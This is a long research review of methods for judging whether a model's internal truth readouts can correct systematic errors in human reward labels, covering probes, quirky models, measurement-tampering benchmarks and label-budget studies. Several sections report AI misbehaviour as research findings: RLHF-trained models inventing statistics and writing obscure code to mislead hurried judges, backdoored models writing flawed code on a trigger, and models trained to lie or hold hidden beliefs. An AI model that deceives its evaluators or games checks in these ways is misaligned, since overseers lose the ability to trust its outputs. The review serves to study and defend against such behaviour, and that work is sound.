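Copying makes a consensus look stronger than it is. Suppose 100 writers give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and each had a 60% chance of being right. If they reached their views independently, the odds in their favour are 1.5¹⁰⁰ to 1, and no realistic measurement could outweigh them. If 99 of them copied the first, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, and one decent measurement should settle the matter. A model has to work out who copied whom to judge the claim correctly, but it can often predict what the next writer will say without doing so.

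### Choosing the feature

Even if a model represents the truth separately from human opinion, someone still has to find the right feature by choosing a layer, a prompt, a direction and a sign. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* shows, with a proof about the CCS loss, that consistency can't determine which feature is right. The natural next step is to check which candidate agrees best with human labels.

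Choosing a readout by its agreement with human labels favours human opinion over truth whenever the labels contain systematic errors. If raters are wrong on 5% of items, a readout that matches their opinion on 90% of items agrees with 90% of the labels, while one that matches the truth on 90% of items agrees with only 86%. The truth readout would need to be about 94% accurate to agree with as many labels.

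Using only carefully checked items removes this bias, but a readout of truth and a readout of something correlated with truth can still score equally well. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that researchers can test a readout only on settled claims that they expect the model to know. That excludes many of the questions people would most like to ask, such as whether most people benefit from multivitamins. Among settled claims, the true ones also tend to be easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners, so a readout of any of these properties would get a high score.

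Herrmann and Levinstein earlier studied probes that were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. Accuracy fell to 40–60% when they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Negations are easy to add to a test, but claims on which the truth differs from scientific opinion are much harder to find, because scientific opinion usually changes once someone has convincingly established the truth.

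This problem is less severe than that of fitting a whole reward model to bad labels. Choosing from a short list of features takes only a few bits of information, so bad labels can't add many new errors to the readout. They can only lead developers to choose a feature that already contains errors. Developers could also choose using questions that ordinary raters get wrong and specialists have answered, which would help rule out features that track ordinary opinion. This wouldn't separate the truth from specialist opinion, so the approach is better suited to errors specific to the rater pool than to errors that specialists share.

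Training several reporters and keeping those that agree doesn't avoid the problem. The Alignment Research Center rejected it because, if training favours human simulators, selecting for agreement will tend to favour them too.

### Beliefs and other representations

A model may contain several views of the world that a probe could find, rather than the single view assumed so far. A model that predicts a crime novel has to keep track of what the thief, the guard and the detective each believe, and it may represent these views in much the same way as its own, if it has one. A detective who is usually right would be a particularly misleading target, because a probe that read the detective's view could score well on ordinary questions but be wrong whenever the detective was.

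A model's judgment might also be spread across several parts of the network, each usually right. A probe that read only one part would fail when that part was wrong. Some of the model's knowledge may not be stored explicitly, so a probe would have to infer it from what is stored. A powerful probe could then fill the gaps with its own guesses, which would be hard to tell from the model's knowledge.

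Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a representation a belief:

- Accuracy means that it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence means that it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- Uniformity means that the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- Use means that the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

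Researchers can test for use by changing the representation and checking whether the model's answers get worse in the expected way. These standards would rule out many accidental correlations, but a feature for expert opinion could do well on all four. It would be accurate and fairly coherent, and using it would help a model predict human writing. Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that language models may have no representations that meet the standards. They cite one study as weak evidence against uniformity, because the direction that marked truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities.

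A reward doesn't need to come from a belief in any deep sense, as long as it is correct in the cases raters get wrong. But if a model has several competing views and none of them counts as its own, "reward what the model believes" doesn't specify which one developers should use.

### From facts to values

Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to clear questions about the world, such as whether a diamond is in a room. Raters also judge whether an answer is kind, fair or harmful. What counts as an error in these judgements depends on whether they have a ground truth, and philosophers disagree about that.

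If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, human text is evidence about them from writers who may all share the same bias. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that natural selection shaped moral beliefs because they helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not the beliefs were true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider what this debate means for the values developers should give AI. If the arguments are right, some moral errors could appear in nearly every label and nearly every book. Physical observation couldn't reveal these errors, although people do sometimes notice that something they do violates a principle they accept.

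Another view is that the right values are those people would hold after careful reflection. On this view, a hurried rater can be wrong, and text contains some of the evidence needed to correct the mistake, such as arguments, regrets and changes of mind. This view is the most favourable to a readout. But people do most moral writing without much reflection, so a model may represent what people usually say far more clearly than what they would conclude after reflection.

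If the aim is only to satisfy the raters' own preferences, their labels need much less correction. Raters can still misread an answer or miss its consequences, but a readout that contradicted their considered preferences would be wrong.

Choosing the feature is also harder for values. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth notes that even if human values had a simple representation in a network, people might not recognise it, because nobody knows whether to look for a ranking of outcomes, a set of rules or something else. A model is also likely to represent what many different groups say about right and wrong. Labels from one group will usually fit that group's opinions better than any broader concept of human values, and the more of these group opinions the model represents, the more likely one of them will fit best.

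Researchers could test this by training a model only on text from a time when most writers accepted slavery, then checking whether any simple feature classifies slavery as wrong. Finding one would be encouraging, but they would know which feature to look for only because people have since changed their minds about slavery.

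## The case for keeping human labels and repairing them with a few trusted ones

A developer can keep human judgement as the standard while accepting that raters make systematic errors and that a readout may repeat them. On this view, a model learns what people want from labels, and nothing inside the model can fully replace them. Wen and colleagues found, using poems about the sun, that a label-free method can't discover a personal preference, but a few labelled pairs could convey it.

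Developers who keep human labels can make them more accurate by asking people only about items they judge well, paying for a small number of careful labels, or working out how raters err and correcting for it.

### Labels on easier items

Even experts are unreliable on some questions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which people who had or were studying for doctorates got as many as 40% of certain specialised physics problems with objective answers wrong. One response is to collect labels only on easier items and rely on the model to generalize to harder ones.

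Hase and colleagues tested this on school science, high-school and college science and maths, trivia that requires combining several facts, and maths word problems. They ranked the questions by six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps, and by one measure based on models' performance. They then gave a model easy questions with correct answers and tested it on hard ones. For comparison, they also tested it with no examples and with hard examples. The share of the possible improvement that came from easy examples is

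(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

where each term is an accuracy on the hard questions. If a model scored 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the share would be 80%.

When Llama-2-70B, a large open model from 2023, was given eight or ten solved examples in its prompt, the share was between 70% and 100% on all six human measures. The share fell as the gap in difficulty grew. On college questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

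In one test, Hase and colleagues mislabeled hard questions twice as often as easy ones. Once the error rates reached 10% for easy questions and 20% for hard ones, models trained on easy questions did better on hard questions than models trained on hard questions did. The test varied how often the labels were wrong, not whether the errors followed a pattern. Training on easy questions would probably have had a bigger advantage if the errors had followed a pattern, because a model can learn one.

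Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, perhaps by pointing it to a representation of truthfulness. One of their methods was a linear probe on frozen activations, so developers don't always have to choose between human labels and a readout. They can fit a readout to labels that people get right.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker generalization. Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty with the Rasch model from educational testing, which gives the chance of a correct answer as 1 / (1 + e⁻⁽ᶿ⁻ᵝ⁾), where θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the question's difficulty. The test-takers were more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. They split each benchmark into ten difficulty levels and trained models on one level at a time. The gains were mostly at nearby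 levels, and training on a distant level sometimes made a model worse than it had been before training.

The two results are hard to compare. Kordi and colleagues measured improvement over the original model, so a small gain could mean that the model had little room to improve. Their difficulty levels also reflect what models find hard, which matched human measures of difficulty poorly. Human difficulty matters more for repairing labels, because it affects where the labels are reliable. The poor match might even help, since the questions people find easy would include many that models find hard.

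Raters can get even easy questions wrong. Most people misname the capital of Pennsylvania, for example, though the question is easy by school standards. Trusted labels therefore have to come from questions whose answers someone has checked. Even correct labels may not be enough, because in tests by Canavan and colleagues, prominent features other than truth caused errors in easy-to-hard methods too.

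### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Developers who need labels on hard items have to decide how much to spend on each one. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using notional prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a cheap one from a small language model. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on cheap labels first and then on correct ones, and varied the split. The table shows the best results averaged over three tasks.

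| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes:

- **Quantity-dominant:** The budget is so small that a developer should buy only cheap labels, because the few correct ones it could cover wouldn't train the model.
- **Mixed:** The developer can afford enough cheap labels that more of them would hardly help, so the rest of the money should go on correct ones. At $257, each kind took roughly half of the money.
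- **Quality-dominant:** The developer can afford enough correct labels to train the model without any cheap ones.

More capable models needed fewer correct labels. On a set of exam questions, even 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, while 256 brought out most of the 70B version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten correct labels, although OpenAI's earlier training may have made these questions especially easy for it. These results are encouraging for relying on a few trusted labels, but the errors in the cheap labels came from a small model, so the experiment doesn't show how many correct labels it would take to undo a mistake that people share.

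It also matters which items get the correct labels. Mallen and Belrose tried using them on the items the model was least certain about after training on cheap labels, which raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257. This is less promising for systematic errors, because a model that has learned such an error will often be confident about it, and the correct labels would go to other items. A lie detector that reads the model's activations could instead be used to select labels for expert review.

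Newer methods divide the labelling differently. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a method that uses AI labels where they seem reliable and expert labels for the rest. In a test on political bias in news articles, using GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%, while choosing between them for each article saved about 42%. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) splits a budget between types of human judgement to minimise random error in the final estimate, but this doesn't remove errors that all the raters make.

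Raters may also let an AI system answer for them. To discourage this, *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes mixing in "sentinel" items with known answers and paying raters a bonus for answering them correctly. These items could also reveal systematic errors, but only where someone already knows the answer. Random checks can miss rare errors. If raters make a systematic error on 1% of items, a random sample of 100 trusted labels has a 37% chance of including none of those items.

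### Subtracting the raters' mistakes

If developers knew exactly how raters err, they could correct the labels without buying new ones. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability and the true preferences together, using cases where raters disagree. This can reduce individual errors, but it can't detect a mistake that all the raters share.

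Other researchers have tried to learn a person's biases from behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports that learning an unknown bias worked better than assuming that people act perfectly or make only random mistakes. A bias can even make behaviour more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger. An optimist risks falling in to reach the larger reward, which reveals what that person wants.

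Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants. They describe a person using a reward R, for what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour, mistakes included. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some possible planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour anyway.

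Suppose a rater always picks the answer that agrees with the user, even when the user is wrong. At least three explanations predict the same labels.

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses | Pick when the user is right | Pick when the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Trusts the user about what is correct | Agreeing answer | Agreeing answer |
| Agreement with the user | Makes no mistakes | Agreeing answer | Agreeing answer |
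| Disagreement with the user | Always picks the less wanted answer | Agreeing answer | Agreeing answer |

A developer can't find out whether a rater wants correct answers or agreement by collecting more labels that favor agreeing with the user. Those labels are accurate if the rater wants agreement, but if the rater wants correct answers, they are wrong whenever the user is wrong, and the developer should reverse them in those cases.

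Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule out the third explanation, absurd as it seems, by the usual method of preferring simple ones. For any planner p, they define an opposite planner −p, which treats every reward as p would treat its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. The reversal adds very little to the length of the description, so an explanation in which people want the exact opposite is almost as simple as the original.

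They also show that some other odd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, are about as simple as any explanation can be. They argue only informally that the sensible explanation is more complex, but the result about opposites doesn't depend on that claim.

Developers need some assumption about what people want or how they make mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a "normative assumption". For factual labels, developers can often reasonably assume that raters are trying to give the correct answer, then use trusted labels to find where they fail. This is harder for values, because if a rater prefers a supportive but misleading reply, someone has to decide whether that is a mistake or a real preference.

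Knowing how a person reached a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and bets against Bob. She may want money and have calculated that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or she may want Bob to win and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is stronger. An observer who correctly understood Alice's reasoning could tell which explanation is right. A probe on a language model can't supply this evidence directly, because it reads the model's representation of the rater and not the rater's own reasoning.

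### Modelling what raters believe

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that raters judge what they believe an AI system did. In their example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but people watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. A developer who knew what the raters believed could count their approval in favour of grasping rather than what the hand actually did.

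In Lang and Forré's model, a rater's score is a sum over features of the AI's behaviour. Each feature contributes the amount the rater believes is present, multiplied by how much the rater values it. To correct the score, a developer replaces the believed amounts with the true ones.

Suppose a rater values working code at 2 points and a security flaw at −5. Two programs work but have the same flaw. The rater notices it in the first program and gives a score of −3, but misses it in the second and gives a 2. A developer who knows what the rater noticed can infer from the difference that the rater values the flaw at −5, and correct the second score to −3.

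If the rater had missed the flaw in both programs, the scores would not show how bad flaws are, and a reward fitted to them might even favour flaws. Raters can miss some problems, but they must sometimes notice each kind. More precisely, Lang and Forré prove that the scores determine the correct reward if every feature combination that can occur is a weighted sum of the combinations raters believe they see.

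In practice, nobody has a full list of what raters notice. Lang and Forré propose using a capable model's activations as the features, and a second version of that model to imitate the raters' beliefs. The second version could be an earlier, less capable one, or the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator. Developers would fit a linear probe to the human scores using the second version's activations, then apply that probe to the capable model's activations.

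This method would combine human labels with a readout, but Lang and Forré haven't tested it and consider the imitation step the most speculative part. It can correct an error only where the capable model and the imitation represent the situation differently, so the error will remain if both have learned the same misconception from human text.

A simpler version may work when raters make mistakes only because they can't see everything. Developers would train the reward model on exactly what the raters saw, then give it the full information when scoring new behaviour.

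### When nobody can supply a trusted label

The main objection is that trusted labels are unavailable for tasks beyond human ability. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that feedback on such tasks will typically be biased in unknown ways and that different people may make the same mistakes. Success on easier tasks doesn't fully answer this objection. Hase and colleagues could use only test questions that people had answered reliably, and they caution that their results may not apply to unsolved scientific questions.

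Supporters can reply that people don't have to judge the hardest tasks unaided. Lang and Forré cite work in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. They also cite experiments in which debates between AI systems helped human judges identify the truth. Such help could let people give trusted labels on more tasks, although the AI systems could also mislead them.

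Switching to a readout doesn't remove the need for trusted labels either, because someone still has to check that the readout is right. As Canavan and colleagues point out, without ground truth "failures could happen silently". The objection is strongest for errors that people never notice, even with help, because no human label would reveal them.

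## Building a test in which the truth is known and the raters are misled

Advocates of readouts, sceptics and defenders of human labels disagree about the items that raters get wrong. Ordinary data can't resolve this disagreement, because the raters' label is usually the only answer on record. Researchers therefore build testbeds where they know the correct answers and deliberately introduce controlled errors into the supervision. They can then count how often a reward model or a readout is right on the items where the supervision is wrong.

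### What a testbed needs

A testbed for this question has to meet five conditions:

- The experimenter knows the right answer to every item, from a source that doesn't share the raters' errors.
- The raters' errors are systematic.
- There is evidence that the model knows the right answers. Without it, a readout might fail because there was nothing to find.
- Nobody uses the right answers to fit the method or choose its settings.
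- The experimenter says whether the error also appears in the model's training text. If the text corrects the error, a successful readout shows that pool errors are fixable but leaves shared errors untested.

Exact ground truth is hard to get even in programming, where a computer can run tests on any program. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined tasks in which an AI system has to fix a reported software problem and automated tests decide whether it has succeeded. Language models audited 2,001 of these tasks and flagged 55% as having tests that would reject some valid fixes, often because the tests required an exact string or an interface that the problem description didn't mention. In one pool, 74% of the tasks that the model attempting them never solved had this flaw, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Adding one sentence to a task's description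 raised the number of passes from zero to seven in eight attempts. A readout that correctly approved such valid fixes would appear wrong, especially on the hardest tasks.

The test also needs a separate check that the model knows the truth. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model may give a wrong answer about an event because its training data ended too early, in which case its activations can't reveal the truth. The paper therefore recommends restricting such tests to "known falsehoods", where the model believes one thing and says another. A simple check is to ask each question neutrally and keep only those the model answers correctly, although this discards anything the model knows but doesn't express.

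### Raters who forget to carry

Suppose raters check sums of two-digit numbers but forget to carry from the units column. For 47 + 38, they add 7 and 8 to get 15 and write down the 5, then add 4 and 3 and write down 7. They accept 75 and reject the correct answer, 85.

A sum involves a carry when its unit digits add up to ten or more. This is true of 45 of the 100 possible pairs of unit digits (one pair starting with 1, two starting with 2, and so on up to nine starting with 9), so the raters work out the right answer to about 55% of sums.

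An experimenter could build such a test from 1,000 sums, showing half with the right answer and half with an answer that is ten too low.

| Statement | Carry needed | Truth | Rater's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 + 35 = 77 | No | True | True |
| 42 + 35 = 67 | No | False | False |
| 47 + 38 = 85 | Yes | True | False |
| 47 + 38 = 75 | Yes | False | True |

The raters are right about all 550 or so statements that need no carry and wrong about the other 450. The choice of wrong answer matters because the raters would correctly reject a statement such as 47 + 38 = 81, and that item couldn't distinguish a readout of the truth from a readout of what the raters would say.

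A readout that copies the raters and one that tracks the truth perfectly would differ only on the carry items. Across all items, the readout that copies the raters would be right 55% of the time, which could be mistaken for a weak ability to detect the truth. On the carry items alone, it would score 0%, and the perfect truth readout would score 100%. Random guessing on 450 items would usually score between 45% and 55%, so the test can easily distinguish these cases.

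The experimenter also has to decide which labels the method gets. If it gets the raters' labels on every item, copying the raters fits all of the labels and the truth fits only 55% of them, so a readout could learn the truth only if something other than the labels favored it. If it gets labels only on items that need no carry, copying the raters and giving the true answer fit equally well, and the experiment shows which of the two the method learns. This second setup tests easy-to-hard generalization.

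An experimenter can easily check whether a model knows the right answers here by asking it to add. Forgotten carries are also fairly clearly a pool error, since sums in textbooks and on receipts nearly always include the carries. The example therefore favors readouts. To study a shared error, the experimenter would have to train a model on text in which most sums were wrong in the same way, much as Krestnikov did with false rules of arithmetic.

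Researchers can vary this plan. For example, they can put the errors into preferences between answers, as with the DolusChat dataset of truthful and deceptive replies, or add distracting features to the items, as Canavan and colleagues did.

### Alice's answers and Bob's

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built the models that made errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, as part of a testbed described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They prepared 12 sets of yes-or-no questions and gave each question two labels, a correct one for prompts that mentioned "Alice" and one that followed a false rule for prompts that mentioned "Bob".

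| Question | When Bob says yes |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | It is the largest city in the region |
| Is this sum correct? | Its first digit is one too high, as in 47 + 38 = 95 |
| Is this review positive? | It contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words |
| Did this author write this book? | The author's first name is right |

The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each set, producing 96 "quirky" models. The largest had 12 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. They then trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. A probe that had learned the truth should keep giving Alice's answers on Bob's prompts, rather than switching to Bob's answers as a probe that predicted the model's output would.

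Probes on the middle layers mostly matched the truth, but some on the later layers matched Bob's answers instead. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer at which a probe reached 95% of the best margin over guessing on Alice's prompts. If the best AUROC was 0.90, for example, the margin over guessing (0.50) was 0.40, and they would take the first layer to reach 0.88. They used only Alice's prompts because choosing the layer that did best on Bob's would have meant looking at the correct answers.

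They reported the share of a gap that each probe recovered:

(Probe − Floor) / (Ceiling − Floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained to give correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap on average. A stricter test used probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap.

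Mallen and colleagues also tested contrast-consistent search, which looks for truth through consistency under negation. It recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when fitted to all the questions, including Bob's, even though its main advantage was supposed to be that it could use unlabelled questions of every kind. When the researchers varied the wording of the questions for one model, the method recovered nothing, while the best probe trained on labels still recovered 83%.

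The team drew ten million probes at random and used easy labelled questions only to decide which end of each one meant "true". Fairly accurate probes were common even among these, so a high score from a single probe is weaker evidence than an average over many models and datasets.

The experiment makes it plausible that a model can keep a usable representation of the truth while it gives systematically false answers. But the design helps the probes in several ways that real rater errors wouldn't:

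- Fine-tuning taught each model the correct answers at the same time as Bob's. Raters who forget to carry don't come with a second group of raters who remember.
- A name in the prompt announced every error.
- The false rule was a late and usually small adjustment to a model that had already finished pretraining. A misconception that the model picked up from most of its training text may have no correct version stored beside it.

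The rule about capitals comes closest to a mistake people actually make, since it would make Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania. But the models learned it poorly. The floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so a probe had almost no gap to recover.

Mallen and colleagues also raise a possibility that their design can't cover. A model might never use the truth to produce its answers, and instead rely on something that matches the truth wherever people can check. A probe trained on Alice's prompts would then have no truthful process to learn from.

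### Checks that all pass

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) replaced the raters with automatic checks that can be fooled. One of their four datasets retells the story of the diamond in the vault as short Python programs. A list holds a diamond, a "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and three checks then report the shine, hardness and written description of what is in the list. Suppose the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and the protector has overwritten the other two checks so that they always pass. All three checks then pass even though the diamond is gone. The experimenter knows for certain that it is gone because the program's state records it.

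Each dataset has a trusted part, where the checks always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. The method gets no true labels for the untrusted part. The vault dataset has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones for training. In 10% of the untrusted programs, every check passes although the diamond is missing. The score is an AUROC calculated only on programs where all the checks pass, so a method that relied only on the checks would score 0.5.

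The other datasets use stories about an AI system that either earns a profit or fools its auditors, passages of text that a language model has altered, and functions that may pass their tests without being correct. For example, if the tests for an addition function are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, a function that doubles its first number passes both.

Roger and colleagues' most interesting method trains a probe on a model's activations to recognise cases in which the checks disagree. If two checks pass and one fails, something has probably interfered with them, and the probe may also recognise cases in which the interference made every check pass. On the vault programs, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 with a model of only 350 million parameters. It was also the best method on the stories, though well behind a probe trained on the true labels. Some probes fitted only to trusted stories scored clearly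 below 0.5, so a developer who used them as a reward would have favoured the frauds.

On the functions dataset, no method clearly beat simple fine-tuning. This is weak evidence against the methods, because the test requires a model that knows the answer, and this model hardly understood the task. It predicted individual test results with an AUROC of 0.77 and did badly even when the researchers trained it on the true labels.

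Disagreement between raters could be used in the same way as disagreement between checks. If a third of the raters remember to carry, the vote is split on every item that requires carrying, and a probe could learn what those items have in common even though the majority is wrong on all of them. If every rater forgets, the votes are unanimous and the method has no disagreement to learn from.

Roger and colleagues chose not to solve the problem by asking a language model whether the diamond was still there, although a good model could have answered for some of the datasets. They expected a model to give the answer people would believe on questions that people can't judge, because no text pairs such questions with answers that required superhuman understanding. They also call the vault programs their least realistic dataset. People wrote the tampering by hand, and no system in the experiment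 learned to evade the detector.

### Three minutes to judge an answer

Bob's rule and the vault's checks are both artificial. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used human judges and let their mistakes arise from lack of time. (Jiaxin Wen also led the later work on internal coherence maximisation.)

In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model had chosen the right answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or word pieces. They also saw the model's argument for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit established the ground truth. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average. The evaluators judged answers from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which.

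The researchers used three rewards. The first came from a model trained on the general preferences of users of a public chatbot site, and the second from a model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. The third, for programs, depended on the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that hurried programmers try only a few simple ones.

| Task and reward | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
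|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but their wrong answers became more convincing, with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

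A rise from 46.7% to 70.2% matters more than its size suggests because it crosses 50%. If eleven judges each had an independent 46.7% chance of accepting a wrong answer, their majority vote would accept 41% of wrong answers, compared with 92% if each judge's chance were 70.2%.

Wen and colleagues then tried a probe based on the difference between a model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" The probe had separated good from bad programs with an AUROC of 0.993 on a model with a planted backdoor, which made the model write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. On programs from the model trained with reinforcement learning, the probe did little better than guessing, even though the researchers reported the best result over all the settings they tried.

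This is a good reason to distrust results from planted errors. A model trained to write bad code on cue may carry a clear internal mark of that cue, which a model that has drifted into writing plausible bad code may lack. The experiment doesn't show that truth readouts fail where people do, because the probe targets something like bad intent rather than incorrect code, and nobody established that this model could tell its wrong programs from its right ones.

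In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged how Wen and colleagues trained their models. They found that the training code cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length, which made about 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer, according to GPT-4o. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues gave the full passages to both the model being trained and the reward model, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They tested only the reward based on general preferences and didn't repeat the study with human judges. They also found a less serious fault in the programming task, where about a third of the problems exceeded the length limit.

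*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. The team says that many developers cut long inputs to save computing power, and that it hid the passages from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check them. The reply is a reasonable defence of the study as a testbed, where it doesn't matter how a model came to write misleading answers, but a poor defence of the broader claim that standard training produces them. The short passages also weaken the testbed, because a model given a tenth of a story often lacks the information needed to answer correctly, and then no readout could recover the right answer.

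### Checking what a test model believes

Researchers building more recent testbeds have been more careful to check what the model knows. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to lie and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might produce the sentence automatically. A lie detector that didn't flag the claim would then be right, but the experimenter would count it as wrong.

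Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 models with hidden beliefs and verified the beliefs in two ways. They kept only the responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. For some of the models, they also tested whether the belief affected unrelated tasks. One model had learned to believe the user was a woman and to deny knowing it. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. On tasks like this, models with a belief about gender acted on it 60% of the time when built on one base model and 78% when built on a newer one.

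The team tested three detectors that use activations or output probabilities. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, the detectors' median scores were 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained models, the scores fell to 0.50–0.65. One probe still scored 0.85 when a prompt produced the gender behaviour, so the fine-tuning probably made that behaviour harder for it to detect. The method an experimenter uses to produce a falsehood can therefore change the result as much as the choice of probe.

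The results are slightly less discouraging if the probe is used as a reward, because reinforcement learning doesn't need a cut-off, only scores that rank better answers above worse ones. One probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, but its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. It still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, even though the cut-off the researchers had set on ordinary text no longer separated the two.

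Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that all such testbeds can include only beliefs that are already detectable in some way, because researchers can't prove that a model secretly believes something without a way to detect the belief. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Their testbed also has no misled raters, though a testbed about labelling errors could use its method for verifying what a model knows.

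### Putting the error in the training text

Bob's false rules, the fooled checks and the judges' hurried mistakes do not change the model's pretraining text, so none of these designs can show how a readout behaves when the raters' error also appears in that text. An experimenter can create such a shared error by training a model from scratch, as Krestnikov did, but this is affordable only for small models or narrow subjects.

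An easier way is to write many synthetic documents that treat a false claim as true and continue training an existing model on them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied how deeply models accept claims planted this way, partly by training probes to distinguish them from true ones. Because synthetic documents differ in style from ordinary text and come late in training, such a probe might detect where a claim came from rather than whether it is false. To prevent this, the researchers also planted true facts through synthetic documents. An experiment with planted worksheets without carrying would need the same control, such as correct worksheets on an unfamiliar topic.

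Planting each fact separately takes a training run per fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model once, on many examples, to accept any false claim in a marked part of its prompt. This method came close to separate training on some evaluations and fell short on others, and it improved with more training facts.

With both techniques, as with Bob's rules, the model has usually been exposed to the truth before the falsehood, so a readout that gives the right answer may be recovering what the model learned from its original training text.

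History supplies errors that don't have to be planted. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used false statements that people of an earlier era believed, along with statements that were false by that era's standards too. The direction of a probe that separated these two groups was almost unrelated to that of a truth probe. This suggests that "people believed this" and "this is true" can be separate features inside a model, as advocates of readouts hope. However, present-day models have also been trained on the corrections, so they don't share these old errors. The truth probe may also track how coherent or likely a statement sounds, and if so, it could give a plausible old mistake a high score.

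## Do models know more than they say?

The case for reading a reward from activations depends on the activations containing information that the model's answers leave out. Otherwise a developer could ask the model instead, and a probe would add nothing.

However, a model's output contains more than its answer. Before writing each word, a language model computes a score for every word it might write next, and these scores set each word's probability. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% will usually both answer yes, but anyone who can see the probabilities can tell them apart. The network computes the scores from its activations and picks the answer from the scores, so it can lose information at either step.

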